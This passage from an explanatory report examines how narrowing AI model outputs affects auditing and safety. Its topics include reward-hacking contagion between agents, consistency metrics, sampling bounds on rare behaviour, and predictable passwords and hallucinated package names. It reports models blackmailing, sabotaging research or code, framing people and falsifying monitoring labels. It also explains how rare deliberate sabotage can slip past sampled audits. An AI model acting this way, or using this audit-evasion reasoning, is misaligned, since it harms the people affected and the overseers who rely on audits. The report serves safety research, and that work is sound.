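Hacking spreads if kθ/u is greater than 1, where k is the number of references, θ is the chance of copying, and u is the share of tasks that agents solve. With five references and a 10% chance of copying, this ratio is 0.6 when agents solve 80% of tasks and 1.7 when they solve 30%. Hacking spreads more easily on hard tasks because fewer honest solutions compete with it.

### Why contagion is a different problem

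Shared narrowness makes copies of a model fail together even if they never communicate, because the same weights respond to the same conditions in the same way. Contagion needs a channel, such as shared code or a common record, but it can also occur between models with different weights. It has spread from small open models to much more capable commercial ones.

In the example of 1,000 deployments, correlation made failures cluster but left the average at 10 a day. Contagion raises the average, because agents that would have worked honestly alone begin to cheat. Tests of single agents would therefore underestimate the number of failures, even if they measured each agent's behaviour perfectly.

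Using a mixture of models is a reasonable defence against a shared blind spot, but it gives limited protection when the models read one another's work. Developers can instead restrict what agents see. Vaid's results suggest removing rejected cheats from shared records, because agents can still see the method if a cheat is only labelled as rejected. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced the number of hacks in the final work, although separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

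Shared weights can still affect how far contagion spreads. If one copy of a model readily imitates a cheat, the others probably will too, so a team made up entirely of that model would have no resistant members. In a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents, every member might resist. Neither study measured how varied the models' strategies were, so we do not know whether narrowing makes a model more or less likely to copy others. Developers can distinguish failures caused by shared weights from those caused by contagion by running the same agents with and without access to one another's work. Failures from shared weights will appear in both conditions, and failures from contagion only when the agents have access.

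## Repeated sampling and audits: is a narrow model easier to predict and check?

An auditor who tests one copy of a model learns about every deployment, and narrowing could reduce the number of runs that this takes.

Suppose an auditor runs two models 20 times each on the same prompt. The varied model has 50 equally likely behaviours. The narrow model shows one behaviour in 99% of runs and another in 1%. After these runs, the chance that the next one shows something new is 67% for the varied model and 0.8% for the narrow one. The auditor can therefore predict the narrow model much better. But there is an 82% chance that the auditor has not seen its rarer behaviour, which matters if that behaviour is harmful.

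### How consistent are current agents?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If it succeeds with probability p, its consistency score on that task is

(2p − 1)².

The score is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, so a high score is not evidence of competence.

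Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different scores. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04, while one that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the second agent is easier to manage, because developers can identify the tasks it fails and avoid giving it those tasks while they debug the failures.

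Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their logs harder to audit.

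Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Reasoning models were more reliable overall than other models, but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. Some models became more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed every time.

The scores may even be too high, because the researchers turned off random sampling where the models allowed it, and many deployments leave it on. Estimating the score from only five runs also biases it upwards, since an agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. Any narrowing these models have undergone has not made their results on long tasks predictable.

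### Scattered and systematic errors

A model can be wrong in the same way every time or in different ways on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these cases by splitting error into bias and variance. In the version that uses squared distances,

E‖f − y‖² = ‖f̄ − y‖² + E‖f − f̄‖².

Here y is the correct answer, f is the model's answer on one attempt, and f̄ is the average of f over many attempts. Each answer is a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total error.

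| Answers to one question | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Correct half the time, otherwise one wrong answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Correct half the time, otherwise one of three wrong answers | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Correct 90% of the time, otherwise one wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main results use KL divergence instead of squared distance, but the versions gave similar results. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks covered science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function.

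Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, so the researchers controlled for difficulty by dividing the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, despite similar accuracy. Differences between questions therefore can't fully explain the pattern, but the result doesn't show that length itself causes incoherence, since a model may write more when it is already confused.

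Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. They still made fewer errors overall. In the optimiser task, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Allowing more reasoning lowered incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

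The measure used by Hägele and colleagues gives only limited support for their conclusion that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. As the last row of the table shows, an error that is rare on a given question counts almost entirely as variance, whatever its cause. A model that deliberately sabotaged 1% of its runs would have an incoherence of 99%, the same as a model that made an innocent mistake just as often.

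The researchers judged that the tasks also had no serious flaw in the training objective. They expect bias to dominate when the objective is flawed, because a more capable model would then pursue the wrong objective more reliably. The digit experiment by Moya and colleagues fits this expectation, since the trained model passed a faulty checker almost every time but was almost always wrong.

### How narrowing changes the errors

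Hägele and colleagues did not compare models before and after RLVR, but the earlier example of models A and B shows how narrowing can lower incoherence. Model A often failed on both problems, while model B usually solved one and never solved the other. If all the wrong attempts at a problem give the same wrong answer, incoherence is 30% for model A and 8% for model B. Model B makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them are systematic.

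GRPO can make such errors permanent, because a problem provides no training signal when every rollout fails. A method that works on most training problems can also become so common that the model uses it on problems where it fails.

Systematic errors are easier to catch than occasional ones only if the auditor knows the right answer. If a model errs on every attempt, one run is then enough to find the problem. If it errs on 10% of attempts, the auditor needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an error, and another 29 clean runs to check a repair with the same confidence. With an answer key, systematic errors are also easier to reproduce and fix.

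Without one, the advantage reverses. An auditor can find scattered errors by running the model several times and looking for disagreement, but a systematic error produces no disagreement. Voting can likewise correct occasional errors but not constant ones.

Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern by drawing 320 answers per science question from o4-mini and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the last row of the table, averaging nine attempts would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and leave the squared bias at 0.02. An agent often can't average repeated attempts, because it can't undo a payment or a file deletion and try again.

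### Predicting a model from one run

Repeated runs take a lot of compute when each one contains thousands of tokens. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained forecaster models to predict what further runs would show. Each forecaster starts as a copy of the target model. It reads the prompt, reasoning and answer from a single run, then predicts either how likely the target is to repeat its answer or how much removing each part of the prompt would change that answer.

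To create training examples, the researchers ran the target ten times on each prompt. For the second prediction, they also ran it ten times on each shortened version. The problems covered mathematics, logic and fact-checking. The researchers compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs but had no special training.

| Target: Qwen3.5-2B | Chance of repeating the answer | Effect of removing part of the prompt |
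|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |

The figures are rank correlations with the target's measured behaviour, so 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no better than chance. The forecasters used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computing power. When the target was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, their correlation for repeated answers fell from 0.568 to 0.316 without the reasoning. Reasoning can therefore help to predict a model's behaviour even when a reader can't easily see how.

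Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for the Olmo model on two datasets and tested them on a third. The forecasters transferred poorly to new kinds of problems. The table shows the correlations for repeated answers.

| Dataset left out | No further training | After up to about 600 training steps on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.242 | 0.539 |
| Logic | 0.005 | 0.438 |
| Mathematics | 0.118 | 0.193 |

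An auditor would therefore need examples from each new kind of task, including the repeated runs that the forecaster is meant to replace. Predictions about removing parts of the prompt transferred better, with correlations of 0.368 to 0.650 before further training.

A forecast that the model will repeat its answer also doesn't show that the answer is right or safe. The training examples came from about ten runs per prompt, so they contain little information about behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Levy and colleagues did not test whether narrower models are easier to forecast.

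### What clean test runs cannot rule out

Rare behaviour is the main weakness of any audit that relies on sampling. As in the pass@k formula, the chance that n independent runs all miss a behaviour with probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, an auditor who sees no instances of a behaviour in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out a rate just under that.

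| Rate of the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 test runs | Expected cases in ten million uses | Clean runs needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 100 | 300,000 |

Suppose that training lowers the rate of a harmful behaviour from 1 in 1,000 uses to 1 in 100,000. Over ten million uses, the expected number of cases falls from 10,000 to 100, which is a safety gain. But the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 1,000 test runs also falls, from about 63% to 1%, so an auditor could easily conclude that the behaviour has gone.

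This bound is the same whether the model gives 300 identical harmless answers or 300 different ones. It also applies when a developer samples a model for exploits before training.

Repeating prompts can make an auditor overconfident about how a model behaves on other prompts. Suppose an auditor runs 30 prompts ten times each, and the model always behaves the same way on a given prompt. The 300 runs count as only 30 independent tests. If all of them are clean, the auditor can conclude only that the model fails on less than about 10% of prompts. Running 300 different prompts once each would lower this limit to about 1%.

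Narrowing lets an auditor repeat each prompt fewer times and test more prompts instead. But this improves the estimate of how the model behaves in real use only if the test prompts resemble those users will send. Ordinary sampling can also miss abilities that the model retains but does not normally use, and a user may bring these out with an opening that the test prompts lack.

### When agreement hides errors

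Some methods estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and treating disagreement as a warning. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that this warning often disappears in post-trained models. Liu sampled ten short answers to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group with similar text.

Disagreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones on these questions, because every question gets the same score. Liu reports an AUROC of 0.500, which is no better than guessing. AUROC is the chance that a wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a right one. The average entropy of the next token did slightly better, at 0.603. A model can therefore be uncertain about individual tokens and still give the same answer every time.

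This remaining signal is too weak to be a dependable safeguard. On grade-school mathematics, token entropy did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.724. But answer length alone reached 0.849, probably because the model writes more on problems that are difficult for it.

To see where the agreement came from, Liu compared models at different stages of training on 200 of the questions.

| Model or lineage | Stage | Questions with one group of answers |
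|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base model | 1.0% |
| | Fully trained model | 28.5% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | Base model | 0.0% |
| | After SFT | 1.5% |
| | After DPO | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | Base model | 0.0% |
| | After SFT | 0.0% |
| | After DPO and RLVR | 0.5% |

The Qwen result shows that training after the base model can remove most of the disagreement, but Qwen's developers did not release the intermediate checkpoints that would show which stage was responsible. The Tulu lineage went through RLVR, and its ten answers still fell into more than one group on 99.5% of the questions, with an average of 9.3 groups compared with 9.5 for the base model. RLVR therefore doesn't always make sampling useless as a warning, but the comparison can't isolate RLVR's effect because Liu tested DPO and RLVR together, and one stage could have offset the other.

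The 40% figure also depends on the length of the answers, which Liu limited to 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, the share whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 32% at 40 tokens to 10% at 100 and 8% at 200. Longer answers have more room for different wording, so some of the disagreement missing at 40 tokens may have been only about phrasing. When answers were grouped by meaning instead of text, 79% of the original questions had a single group. But when Liu used another model to check a sample of these groups, only 19% of the answer pairs strictly implied each other. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, but an auditor should not treat agreement as evidence that an answer is correct.

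Checking the samples with an identical model would add little, but an answer key, a calculation or a search of reliable sources can still reveal an error that all the samples share.

### Does good behaviour carry over to other prompts?

An auditor who knows exactly how a model behaves on the test prompts still has to judge how it will behave elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show in *Teaching Claude Why* how training on situations close to a test can make this harder. Their test placed Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

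The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for resisting lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

Training directly on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers call this approach risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it. An auditor who used only the original dilemmas would find the model almost perfectly consistent and have little warning of how it behaves in other situations.

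Kutasov and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning the model on conversations in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas. With 3 million tokens of this advice, the model did as well on the original test as it had with 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. It also had the best overall result in a broader audit. Consistently good behaviour on a test can therefore reflect wider improvement, but auditors need different tests to find out whether it does.

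The released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in other ways too. The experiments show how a test can lose its value, but they don't show that narrowing is the cause, because most of them used SFT instead of RLVR and the researchers did not measure the variety of the models' outputs.

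Small changes to a prompt can change behaviour. In one of the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude. Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword their tasks without changing the meaning. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the customer service tasks, but several lost much more on GAIA, where a different reading of the question can lead to a different search.

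New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to anticipate. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers. A blackmail test would not cover these situations, however many times an auditor repeated it.

### When outsiders profit from predictability

Attackers can also run a model repeatedly to learn what it tends to do. For example, programming assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) describes how an attacker could publish malicious code under one of these names. A programmer who follows the assistant's advice would then install it.

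In the study, invented names accounted for an average of at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open models recommended. Spracklen and colleagues collected 205,474 different invented names. If models chose among these names at random, an attacker would have to register a great many of them to catch a few programmers.

But many of the invented package names recurred when the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced them and ran each one ten more times. Help Net Security's *Package hallucination* reports that 43% of the names appeared in all ten repetitions, while 39% did not reappear. An attacker could therefore find the names that recur with a few queries and register only those.

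Newer models still make this mistake. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeats the study with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security organisation, reports rates between 4.62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.10% for GPT-5.4-mini. These are close to the original average for commercial models but far below the rate for the older open models.

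Passwords are a simpler case because they must be hard to guess. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. It received only 30 different passwords, one of which appeared 18 times. Standard strength calculators rated a typical password from the model as excellent, with about 100 bits of entropy. Yet someone who tried the four passwords that appeared more than once would have guessed 24 of the 50.

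GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also produced passwords with strong patterns, such as the same few opening characters. Even at the maximum sampling temperature, Claude's most common password still appeared twice in ten attempts. Coding agents sometimes put passwords like these into software without telling the developer. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually used a secure random generator when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but asking it to "suggest" one could make it write the password itself.

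Models have the same difficulty with other tasks that need randomness. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) asked models to draw random values from known distributions and compared 100 answers per problem with real random samples. No model passed on more than 40% of the 448 problems, even though the test rejected only very clear mismatches. GPT-5.4 passed on about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 5%. If such a model chose which transactions to inspect for fraud, someone who had studied its choices might be able to avoid inspection.

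None of these studies shows that RLVR caused the predictable output. Abaskohi and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models were better at producing random numbers than models with further training, but that work doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR.

Defenders can use the same predictability by querying a model for the package names it often invents, then blocking or registering those names before an attacker registers them. For passwords and random inspections, developers can have the model call a secure random generator, which makes the result unpredictable even if the model's behaviour is predictable.
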